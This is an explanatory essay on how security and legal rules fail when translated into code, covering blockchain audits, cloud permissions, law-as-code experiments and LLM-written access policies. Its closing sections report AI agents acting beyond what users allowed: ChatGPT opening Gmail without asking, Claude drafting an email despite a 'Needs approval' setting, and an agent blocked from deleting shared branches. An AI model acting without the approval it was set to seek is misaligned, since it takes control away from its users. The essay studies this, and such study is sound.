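Projects often pay a security firm to audit a contract's code before putting it on a blockchain. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) compared 23,818 findings that 22 firms published between January 2022 and March 2026 with 218 attacks from the same period. The attacks cost about $7.76 billion in total.

| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
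|---|---|---|
| Errors in the contract's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Arithmetic | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Oracles and price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy (The DAO's flaw) | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | Almost none | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Almost none | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and deception caused 43.9% of the losses. Beyer's headline figure of 49.6% also includes attacks through suppliers' software and votes captured by attackers, such as Beanstalk's. Auditors rarely report such problems because they review one version of the code. Nothing in the code shows that an employee will later lose a key, or that the signers' screen will display the wrong transaction, as it did at Bybit.

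Logic errors may cause such small losses partly because audits catch them. An error that an auditor finds and the developer repairs adds to the findings but never causes a loss. The gap therefore does not show that auditors look for the wrong things. Beyer, who works for an audit firm, concludes only that audits cover less than people assume when they hear the word "security".

The eight largest thefts caused 50.6% of the losses and the twenty largest 71.4%, so how a single theft is classified can change the overall results. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from the Ronin network after getting control of the keys of five of its nine validators. Beyer attributes this theft to compromised keys, but the paper's 2022 total for keys, deception, suppliers and votes combined is only $502 million, so Ronin must be in another category. Moving it into this group would raise the group's share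 of losses from 49.6% to about 58%.

The security firm Hacken found a wider gap over a shorter period. Its *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts 67 incidents and $764 million in losses. Contract flaws caused 44 of the incidents but only about 11% of the losses ($87.7 million). Compromised keys, signers and infrastructure caused 21 incidents and 88.3% of the losses.

KelpDAO and Drift account for $577 million of that quarter's total. Without them, contract flaws would have caused 47% of the losses. Contract flaws are thus the most common cause of incidents, but the rare thefts of hundreds of millions of dollars mostly have other causes. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) gives a median loss of about $219,000 per theft, far below the mean of $4.7 million.

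Most flaws never lead to a theft. Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and most of the money actually at risk was in a small number of contracts. Counting flaws therefore exaggerates the danger, while counting thefts understates it by leaving out flawed contracts that nobody has attacked yet. Beyer also kept only incidents in which the recorded loss matched an actual theft, so the figures largely exclude losses that involved no theft, such as those caused by Aave's price cap.

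### Audited projects that still lost money

Of Beyer's 218 incidents, 105 (48%) hit projects with at least one public audit. That might suggest that audits make no difference, but the figure means little without knowing how many projects had audits. Suppose there are 1,000 projects and 100 thefts, 48 of them from audited projects. (These numbers are invented.)

| Projects with an audit | Theft rate among audited projects | Theft rate among the others |
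|---|---|---|
| 800 | 48 of 800, or 6% | 52 of 200, or 26% |
| 200 | 48 of 200, or 24% | 52 of 800, or 6.5% |

Audits appear to cut the risk by about three-quarters in the first row and to nearly quadruple it in the second. Even the true rates could be misleading about the effect of audits, because a project that holds a lot of money has more reason to buy one and also attracts more thieves.

Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, examined whether anyone had audited the part that failed. They collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found public audits for 68 of the projects. The attack exploited something no audit had covered in 46 of these cases and something an audit had covered in 20. The other 2 were unclear.

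The 46 cases accounted for 94.4% of the money lost in this group, or 72.1% if KelpDAO and Drift are excluded. At Polymarket, a betting site, the attack came through another company's script on the website. At Resolv, which issues a dollar token, the attack began with credentials for GitHub and cloud services and led to the power to create tokens. Resolv had been through 18 audits, according to Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* (2026).

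For the 20 attacks that an audit did cover, the closest audit was 3 to 56 months old, with a median of 18. The auditors may have missed the flaw, or the developers may have left it in place. Gattermayer and colleagues warn that their data can't be used to measure how effective audits are, because it includes no projects that escaped attack. Only one person classified each incident. Two of the three authors work for ack3, which sells reviews that cover more than the code a client asks it to check, so the company benefits if readers conclude that ordinary audits are too narrow.

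Old contracts are a particular weak point. When a project moves to a new version, the old contract usually stays on the blockchain, sometimes with users' money in it, while audits and monitoring move to the new one. The old contract can still be used unless someone built in a way to stop it. Hacken describes how the exchange Raydium had switched off deposits to some old contracts on its website, but anyone could still call the contracts directly, and the exchange lost $1.34 million. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) reports that a growing proportion of attacks on code hit contracts more than a year old.

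### Whether losses from contract flaws are rising

The firms that track thefts disagree about the trend, and even one firm's figures can support opposite conclusions. The table shows Hacken's figures for losses from contract flaws.

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $27.5 million | $86.2 million | Up 213% |
| Second quarter | $263.1 million | $87.7 million | Down 67% |
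| Both quarters | $290.6 million | $173.9 million | Down 40% |
| Both quarters, without Cetus | About $68 million | $173.9 million | Up about 157% |

The $223 million theft from Cetus accounts for most of the difference. The news site Yellow noted at the time that it had shifted the quarter's mix of losses towards contract flaws. Leaving it out gives a better idea of what most attackers were doing, but also removes the kind of event that causes most of the losses.

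CertiK's trend also depends on whether Bybit is included. Its total for all types of loss fell by 46.8% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but without Bybit it rose by about 28%. The choice of starting year matters too. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports figures from Immunefi, a company that runs reward programmes for finding bugs. Losses from attacks on decentralised finance were $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was 74% lower than in 2022 but 27% higher than in 2024.

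Trackers also count different things. TRM Labs recorded 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, while CertiK recorded 344 incidents, down from 345. Only CertiK's count includes phishing, which fell from 132 incidents to 63. Without phishing, CertiK's count rose from 213 to 281, so both firms recorded an increase, though TRM's was larger.

Trackers' loss totals differ less than their incident counts. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites a Quill Audits tally of 87 hacks and $935 million in losses, compared with CertiK's 344 incidents and $1.32 billion. A tracker can miss hundreds of small thefts without changing its total much, as long as it includes the largest ones. Trackers can also agree only because they use the same data, as Immunefi and TRM presumably do, since their figures for the half-year are identical.

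The sources disagree partly about what counts as a contract flaw. Hacken attributes 72 incidents and $173.9 million to contract flaws in the first half of 2026, while CertiK attributes 204 incidents but only $151.6 million. They must have classified or valued some of the larger thefts differently. In June 2026, for example, thieves took about $1.7 million from Taiko's bridge. Hacken lists the theft under contract flaws because a contract accepted false proofs, whereas Gattermayer and colleagues trace it to a signing key kept off the blockchain. Both can be right, since someone with the key might be able to make proofs the contract would accept.

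Loss figures also depend on whether they include money that was frozen or returned. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) describes a tally in which losses from all causes rose by 56.2% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but by only 10.9% after subtracting this money.

Attacks on contract code have probably become more frequent, and most of them are small. AI has made flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. It is harder to tell whether contracts have become riskier, because that depends on how much money is lost relative to how much they hold.

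### Permissions that nobody uses

Theft counts include a bad permission only after someone has abused it. In 2022, Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions themselves. Its *Cloud Threat Actors Have IAM Misconfigurations in Sight* reports that 99% of the more than 680,000 identities (users, programs and roles) it analysed at over 200 organisations had excessive permissions.

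Unit 42's *Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6* counts an identity as overly permissive if it has permissions it has not used in the past 60 days, which explains much of this figure. A program that archives the accounts every December would count as overly permissive for most of the year, even if it had exactly the permissions it needed.

Identities with many permissions are almost certain to fail such a test. Suppose an identity has 100 permissions and, independently for each, a 95% chance of using it within 60 days. The chance that it uses all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so more than 99% of such identities would count as overly permissive, although they use 95 of their 100 permissions on average. Real identities often leave far more unused, because a wildcard such as `iam:Get*` covers many actions and a program may need only two. The 99% figure does not show whether identities leave a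 few permissions unused or many.

Recent use is also a poor guide to which permissions an identity needs. A permission to restore backups may go unused for years and still be essential when a disk fails. At Capital One, the intruder used the firewall role's permission to read storage folders, so a test based on recent use would have counted that permission as active just after the theft.

Narrower definitions produce much lower figures. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could take on. This figure counts organisations instead of identities and covers only one type of role, so it doesn't show that over-permission has fallen since 2022. Tenable and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that find excessive permissions.

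Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks several habits related to over-permission among thousands of organisations, including the use of old access keys, but it gives no overall rate of over-permission. An access key is a credential that a program can use until someone cancels it, so a copy that leaked years ago may still work. Datadog also counts data perimeters, which are rules that block requests from outside a trusted account or network, even when the credentials are valid.

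| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS users with a key over three years old | 20% (2023) | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts with such a key | About 17% (2023) | 29% |
| Applications in Microsoft's Entra ID with such a key | About 17% (2024) | About 13% |
| Organisations whose staff use only central sign-on for AWS | 55% (2024) | 63% |
| Organisations with a data perimeter in AWS | 40% (2025) | 55% |

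The first three rows cover only identities that have an active key. They suggest that organisations are adopting safer methods without always removing the older ones. Datadog counted an organisation as having a perimeter if any one of its policies contained a suitable condition, so the perimeter figure can include organisations with limited protection. Most perimeters protected individual storage folders. Only 2.3% of organisations had put such a condition in a service control policy, which can cover many accounts.

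Default settings matter. Microsoft's cloud automatically creates long-lasting keys for its AI services, and Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using these services had not changed that setting. They may have chosen to keep the keys, but it seems more likely that most never checked the setting. All these organisations are Datadog customers, so they already pay for monitoring and may be more careful than average.

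### Emergency access and quick repairs

Access settings show what people may do, but not how the settings came about or whether people follow them. Hospitals are a good place to study this because a patient can die if a clinician is refused access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict access rules. For example, a doctor may suddenly have to treat a patient from another ward. Hospitals therefore let clinicians override a refusal in an emergency and rely on later checks of the log to catch abuse.

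Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital and found that such exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Staff were in effect ignoring the written access rules and opening whichever records they thought they needed.

This may have been good for patients. It is unclear from the logs whether staff were careless or whether the ordinary rules refused access that they needed every day. But routine exceptions make the later checks much less useful. In another invented example, a hospital has 10,000 emergency accesses a month and each takes five minutes to check, so checking them all would take about five people working full time. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis is then hard to spot among thousands of colleagues doing their jobs.

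A hospital could study the exceptions and change its ordinary rules. If surgeons use emergency access every morning to read the records of patients they will operate on that day, the ordinary rules should let them read those records. The remaining exceptions would be fewer and easier to check.

System administrators face the same pressure when a colleague complains that the system has refused them access. A correct repair allows only the access the colleague should have. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) examines the concern that administrators often grant too much. In 38.1% of the cases studied, the repair introduced a security misconfiguration. Many of these came from trial and error by administrators who had misunderstood why the system refused the request. Most administrators (87%) checked the log messages,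 but only 1.6% looked at the program's source code, so a vague message could easily mislead them.

Feedback makes this worse because administrators hear complaints about too little access but not about too much, so permissions tend to grow over time even if every administrator is trying to help. For example, if an employee cannot open a report and the administrator grants access to the wrong file, the employee complains again within minutes. Opening the whole finance folder stops the complaint, and the repair seems to have worked. Someone else may also have decided who should see that folder, and the administrator may have no record of the decision.

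Complicated rules are harder to repair safely. A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) followed up a 2004 survey of corporate firewalls with a larger one that looked for 36 types of error instead of 12. Both surveys found that companies configured their firewalls poorly and that more complex rule sets contained more errors.

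Part of that link may be simple arithmetic, since 1,000 rules offer more chances for a mistake than 10. A complicated network may also require both more rules and harder decisions, so deleting rules would not necessarily remove errors. Newer firewall software didn't seem to help. Wool suggests this was because the errors involved basic filtering, which had changed little between versions. A survey of this kind also depends on what the researcher counts as an error, since some companies might deliberately use a rule that admits traffic from anywhere.

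### Proving who can read a file

Amazon has had more success with the narrow question of whether anyone outside an organisation can access something. Its tool Zelkova translates access policies into logic and checks every possible request at once. AWS uses it to warn customers about storage that outsiders can access.

Suppose a company's AWS account has the number 111, and one of its storage folders has three rules:

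- Allow anyone in account 111 to read any file.
- Allow anyone at all to read files whose names begin with "public".
- Deny every request that does not use an encrypted connection.

Since a deny beats any allow, a read request succeeds only if this condition is true:

(account = 111 **or** name begins with "public") **and** connection is encrypted

An outsider can read a file exactly when some request meets this condition and comes from an account other than 111. A program called a solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Here it might find an encrypted request from account 222 for a file named "public-prices". If the company deletes the second rule, a successful outside request would have to come from an account that both is and is not 111. This is impossible, so the solver proves that no outsider can read any file under the remaining rules.

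Testing cannot give the same assurance, because no number of refusals rules out a file name that works. A tester in account 222 who asks for "payroll" is refused and might conclude that the folder is closed, although another file name could work. Modern solvers can also handle the network addresses, dates and more complicated text patterns in real policies.

Harrison and colleagues' theorem does not prevent this check, because Zelkova analyzes only what the current policies allow. The result holds only until someone edits a policy, so AWS has to rerun the check after each change. The proof also depends on translating AWS's rules into logic correctly, and it covers only the policies Zelkova examines, so it would still hold if an employee in account 111 downloaded a file and emailed it to a friend.

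Zelkova cannot determine what the owner wanted. A museum may want everyone to see its photographs while a bank wants no outsiders to see its loan applications, but if their policies are identical, the solver gives them the same answers. In the company's folder, the second rule also exposes a file named "publication-budget". The solver can detect that outsiders have access to it, but only someone who knows the company can tell that the author meant to share price lists and forgot about budgets.

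Owners can supply some of this knowledge in advance. A bank could set a rule that no storage folder may be open to outsiders, and have software reject any policy that breaks it. The rule is short and rarely needs an exception, so it is much easier to get right than hundreds of separate policies.

That might not have protected Capital One, because the intruder used the bank's own role and a check for outside access could have passed. A solver can also work out what a firewall's role can read, but only if someone thinks to check for that.

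## Experiments on translating rules into code

Zelkova can prove what a policy allows, but not whether the policy matches the rule people wanted. To test how consistently rules are translated into code, researchers have given the same rule to several programmers, lawyers or AI models and compared the code they wrote. Even for a speed limit, the number of tickets issued for a single drive differed by hundreds between programs.

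### One drive and 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets. The programmers were third-year students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all used the same driving data, from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the same realistic set of speed limits.

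The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Yet the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while the intent group issued one, the journalist Rebecca Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?*. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*.

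A hypothetical drive shows how this can happen. The limit is 55 miles per hour, and a sensor records the speed every second. The car goes at 56 for 40 seconds, drops to 55 for five seconds, and then goes at 57 for 20 seconds. Ten minutes later it goes at 62 for 30 seconds.

| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| For every reading above the limit | 90 |
| For every unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
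| The same, but joining stretches less than a minute apart | 2 |
| For every stretch more than 5 miles per hour above the limit | 1 |
| For every stretch more than 10 miles per hour above the limit | 0 |

All five programs correctly compare the car's speed with the limit. They differ because a speed limit doesn't specify when one offence ends and the next begins. An officer with a speed gun seldom has to decide this, but a program has to when it receives a reading every second.

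The programmers also had to decide how much leniency to allow. Police usually ignore a few miles per hour over the limit, and in the experiment hills pushed the car above the limit even when its cruise control was set correctly. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming officers would be lenient, so enforcing every breach changes the law's effect. They propose keeping human judgment at one stage of enforcement when another is automated. For example, a camera could detect speeding while a person decides whom to fine.

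Programmers can build some leniency into code. Red-light cameras often allow drivers an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Every driver gets the same allowance, whereas a police officer might be lenient only with people they like. But a fixed allowance doesn't help a driver who is rushing an injured child to hospital. Organisations also sometimes choose not to enforce a rule exactly as written. *Inside Baseball* (2026) found a deliberate gap between baseball's written rule and the automated system that calls balls and strikes, even though the rule looks clear.

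Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the students were asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining student said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

### Readers who disagree before anyone writes code

The letter and intent groups differed partly because their instructions did, but people also disagree about whether a rule requires following its letter or its intent. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller by asking ordinary readers whether a rule was broken in cases that violated its text but not its purpose, and in cases that did the reverse. An ambulance entering a park that bans vehicles would violate the text but not the purpose.

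Readers considered both a rule's text and its purpose, but the text had more influence overall. Purpose mattered more when the experiment encouraged quick judgments, and text mattered more when it encouraged careful analysis. A programmer who works through a rule line by line may therefore read it more literally than the people who have to follow it.

*Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) found that people in 15 countries generally favoured a rule's text over its purpose, though by very different margins. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. People also became more literal when they had to give the same answer as a partner without communicating, probably because both partners could see the text but not each other's view of its purpose.

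Literal reading did not produce agreement at West Point, however, because the text of a speed limit includes no rule for counting offences. The participants in these studies also had an easier task than a programmer, because they judged a case in front of them rather than settling cases that nobody has described yet.

### Three coders and one copyright law

Lawyers also encode the same statute differently, even when they use the same notation. In an Australian experiment, three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and exceptions. They first worked independently, then agreed on a common set of terms (the basic facts from which they built rules) and wrote the rules independently again. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives the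 rates of agreement.

| | Terms: exact match | Terms: same meaning | Rules: exact match | Rules: same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working independently | 0–10% | About 50% | 0% | 3% |
| After agreeing on terms | 30–56% | 85% | 10–30% | 26–53% |

Counting only exact matches exaggerates the disagreement between coders. For example, a hypothetical law might let students copy one article from a journal for study. One coder might use a single term, "copies an article for study", while another uses separate terms for the copying, the article and the purpose. Their rules would not match, although both might give every student the right answer. But if one coder allows an article from each issue and the other allows only one from the journal's whole history, some students will get different answers.

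The second column for rules is therefore more informative, and even there agreement never passed 53%. A shared vocabulary helped a great deal, but the coders still combined the same terms in different ways. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, found that checking the code by hand and with software made the coders' rules more similar. These checks could catch breaches of the notation's conventions, but ambiguous sentences and references to other parts of the law still needed legal judgment.

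Researchers increasingly doubt that coders should aim to translate laws literally. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian law on the design and sale of financial products, describe a shift towards interpreting the law so that the code fits it better. This may produce better rules, but it also gives coders more choices on which they can differ.

Three coders can agree and still share a mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Researchers need a correct answer to measure accuracy against, but a court may never have settled the point. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that earlier studies compared encoded rules with an agency's own software, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome. An agency's software can itself be wrong, and a program that averaged income would have matched Robodebt perfectly while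 repeating its error. The 2026 study instead uses independent records to check encoded rules on which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized.

### Fifteen attempts at a bankruptcy tool

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded people turning part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The programmers were advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience.

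The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including child support and similar family payments, debts from certain kinds of fraud, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so this part of the law is clear. Only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly, one from each type of team.

Suppose a user owes both child support and student loans. A typical faulty tool asks about child support, tells the user that bankruptcy will not cancel that debt, and stops, so the user never learns that the student loans might qualify for relief. The three kinds of debt have eight possible combinations, including none, and a tool that stops at the first "yes" gives incomplete advice in the four that include two or more kinds. A programmer who tests one kind of debt at a time would miss this error.

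Other teams misread the passage. Several programmers concluded that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. When one of them questioned this, a teammate replied, "Yeah, which doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying." They followed their reading of the text even though the result seemed wrong to them.

The law students generally understood the law but had trouble explaining it to the programmers. Most wrote an outline of questions for their programmer to follow. Some outlines did not make clear whether the tool should continue after a "yes", and one flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt. The programmers treated these documents as final and sometimes ignored spoken corrections. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

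The two successful teams talked more about what the law meant. In one, a programmer challenged a partner's reading and found a consumer group's explanation online. In the other, the law student learned how the code worked and wrote code-like instructions, while the programmer asked about court decisions.

Mixed teams did handle the vague phrase differently.

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Programmers only | With a law student |
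|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from an unrelated law | 2 | 0 |
| Left it out, so that no student loan could qualify | 1 | 0 |
| Turned the courts' tests into strict questions | 0 | 5 |
| Left the question to an outside lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Most US courts require borrowers to prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts let the judge consider any relevant circumstance. The law students found these tests, which no programmer-only team used, but the resulting tools were still harsher than the courts in most cases. A judge can decide what counts as a good-faith effort for a particular borrower, but a tool has to rely on questions with fixed answers.

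Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not reduce errors. Their sample is too small to show this about legal experts in general, since one success in six and one in nine are compatible with a large benefit or none. The results do show that adding a legal expert is not enough on its own to prevent errors.

### How far the student results apply to professionals

The participants in these experiments had little reason to get everything right. Escher and colleagues paid theirs $20 an hour for a session of up to five hours, and nobody would lose a home because of a mistake. The researchers think these conditions resemble those of small charities and legal hackathons, where volunteers may build a tool in a day. They warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and decades of experience, such as the maker of the tax program TurboTax.

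Professional projects also have weaknesses. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to keep their bids low. Colorado's benefits system, a professional project, contained hundreds of incorrect rules. In discussing the speeding experiment, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that even TurboTax includes many legal judgments that the US tax authority has accepted more or less without question.

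We therefore can't estimate how often professionals fail from the finding that two of the 15 tools were correct, but the causes of the errors are more likely to apply to professionals too. Professional programmers also have to decide how to count offences, and the written instructions they get from lawyers also have gaps. In the experiments, researchers can watch the errors arise, which an auditor who arrives years later cannot do.

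### Access policies written by a model

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested how well Anthropic's model Claude could translate 372 English sentences about who may do what into Rego, a language for access policies. They compared a simple version, which gave the model each sentence in a single prompt, with a staged version, which divided the work into steps and checked the results along the way.

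The single prompt often dropped words that limited a permission. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy give "for their team" as an example. In an invented company with 40 managers who each have a team of ten, dropping that phrase from "Managers may approve expense reports for their team" would let each manager approve reports from all 40 teams, not only their own.

| Request | What the sentence allows | The rule without "for their team" |
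|---|---|---|
| A manager approves a report from their own team | Allowed | Allowed |
| A manager approves a report from another team | Refused | Allowed |
| A clerk approves a report | Refused | Refused |

Each manager should be able to approve reports from only ten people, but can now approve reports from 400. As with Moonwell's missing multiplication, the code still runs normally. Honest managers might never notice the mistake, because everything they try to do works.

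The model also mishandled prohibitions. Asked to encode "Nurses may not change prescriptions", it might write that the system refuses requests by default and add no rule about nurses. A later rule allowing all clinical staff to change prescriptions would then override the default, as it would in AWS, and let nurses change them too.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted three such problems among the 77 sentences for which both versions produced code.

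| Kind of policy | Single prompt got it wrong | Staged version got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| Limits based on ownership, such as "their own records" | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| Limits based on status, such as "pending" orders | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

These percentages rest on very few policies, so the true rates could be much higher or lower. The improvement is still plausible, given how the staged version works. It has the model identify the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose in each sentence before writing any code. Ordinary software then searches the original sentence for words about ownership or status, and sends the code back if the matching condition is missing. A perfect score on ownership and status limits is unsurprising, because the checks look for the same conditions that the test counts. The checks might miss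 a phrase such as "for their team", and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy have yet to add checks for limits such as "during business hours".

The staged version produced a policy that passed every test for 50.3% of the 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of this gain came from attempting more sentences. The single prompt returned code for only 77 sentences, and 57 of those policies passed. On the same 77 sentences, 70 of the staged version's policies passed. Its other 117 correct policies were for sentences where the single prompt returned no code. A missing policy is still a problem, but an administrator will notice it sooner than a policy that silently allows too much.

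Passing the tests doesn't prove that a policy is right, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge. Their system generates the tests from its own breakdown of the sentence. If it overlooked "for their team" at that stage, it might test only a manager and a clerk (the first and third rows of the expense table), and the faulty rule would pass. They plan to separate policy writing from test writing, perhaps by using a different model or a person.

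The sentences are also simpler than what most professionals handle, because each one stands alone, whereas a real company has hundreds of policies that interact. But a professional writing those policies may know from experience that "their team" includes temporary staff, and could ask a colleague what an unclear sentence meant, while the model had to translate it or give up.

Instead of writing code, a company could have a model apply the written rule to each case, but models can also lose track of conditions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that leading models failed on chains of exceptions. For example, a trust might block withdrawals before a child turns 18, except for medical care, but still block them if insurance covers the bill. Logicians designed formal languages to handle such chains exactly, though someone still has to encode the chain correctly.

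### Moving the judgment into the specification

Shay and colleagues thought that a legislature or police force could reduce the variation between programs by writing a detailed specification and testing the software rigorously. A shared vocabulary raised the Australian coders' agreement on rules from 3% to between 26% and 53%, which supports this view. But whoever writes the specification must make the choices previously left to the programmers. In the invented drive, a specification could define an offence as an unbroken stretch more than 5 miles per hour above the limit. Every program would then issue one ticket, but the specification would not settle whether one ticket is fair.

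It is still better to make that choice in a specification, where someone with the authority to make rules can make it once and openly. Robohub reports that Shay and colleagues warned against leaving it to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details changed the results so much. But a mistake in the specification affects every program that follows it. When a law student in Escher and colleagues' study objected that a tool skipped a question, the programmer pointed to the written outline and said any problem must be there, and the team made no further changes.

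A specification can cause the kind of error it should prevent. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's staged version uses a list of the facts that a policy may mention, which stops the model from inventing any. But if the list has no entry for a user's department, the model cannot write a condition about departments, even when the sentence it is translating calls for one. If a company forgot to list teams, code that conforms to the specification could let managers approve everyone's expenses.

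Test scenarios can be used to check the specification itself. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people encode a piece of law together with scenarios that test whether the rules are correct. For example, a law student could write, without reading any code, that a debtor who owes child support and student loans should get advice about both. That scenario would have exposed any bankruptcy tool that stopped after the question about child support, but exposing a tool that failed only for debtors with a fraud debt would have required a separate scenario.

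## AI agents in use: how permissions are set and what has gone wrong

A programmer who encodes a statute at least starts from an official text, whereas an agent's permission rules often come from the person using it, who may write them in seconds because a prompt is interrupting their work. A company can set rules for all its users, but one rule rarely suits everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would stop a user from booking through a specialist travel service, but would be too permissive for someone who never wants to share passport details.

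### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 that adapt an agent's permissions to the individual user, and found three recurring aims.

- Little effort for the user (12 proposals). Some systems accept rules in ordinary language, and others have a model predict suitable permissions from the task.
- Formal specification (11 proposals). The policy has an exact meaning, for example because it labels data as private or public and limits where private data may go.
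- Deterministic enforcement (12 proposals). Ordinary software applies the policy, so the same request always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner also count systems that ask the user each time, although a tired user may not answer the same way twice.

It is hard to make a permission rule both easy to write and formal enough for code to enforce. "Managers may approve expense reports for their team" is easy to write, but a person or a program has to translate it into a formal rule, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that a model often dropped limits like "for their team" when it did this.

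Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three aims. However, they list one system, FORGE, under every aim without explaining what it lacks, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest. They also found that nobody had proved any system's enforcement code correct, and that only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

They then tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

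| Agent | What the user could control | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action that needs permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
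| Claude Cowork | Approve access to a folder | The user could not withdraw that access from an old session |
| Codex | Prompts, or automated review if the user switches it on | The switch covered every tool in the session |

Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a model whose decisions they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling, because "Needs approval" suggests that a person will decide, yet the setting did not guarantee that the user would be asked. The only other options were to always allow the action or always block it. Michael and Roesner reproduced the chatbot's behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

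Michael and Roesner could observe how the products behaved but could not see their code, and companies change these products quickly. In late October, for example, Anthropic began making automated review the default in most of its Claude apps.

### How Claude Code combines rules, automated review and people

Claude Code applies fixed rules before automated review and turns to a person if the review keeps blocking the agent. In auto mode, Anthropic's documentation describes roughly this order:

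1. The user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules come first.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project. Reading changes nothing, and the user can inspect edits afterwards.
3. A second model reviews almost everything else, including most commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user.

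Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug and "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The user has written one rule of each kind.

| Action | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open a source file | Built-in permission to read | Runs |
| Correct the bug | Built-in permission to edit the project | Runs |
| Run the tests | The user's allow rule | Runs |
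| Publish a new release | The user's ask rule | The user decides |
| Change the company's cloud account | The user's deny rule | Blocked |
| Delete branches from the shared server | Automated review | Blocked |

The last row is based on a real incident at Anthropic. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the request was too vague to authorise an irreversible deletion that affects colleagues.

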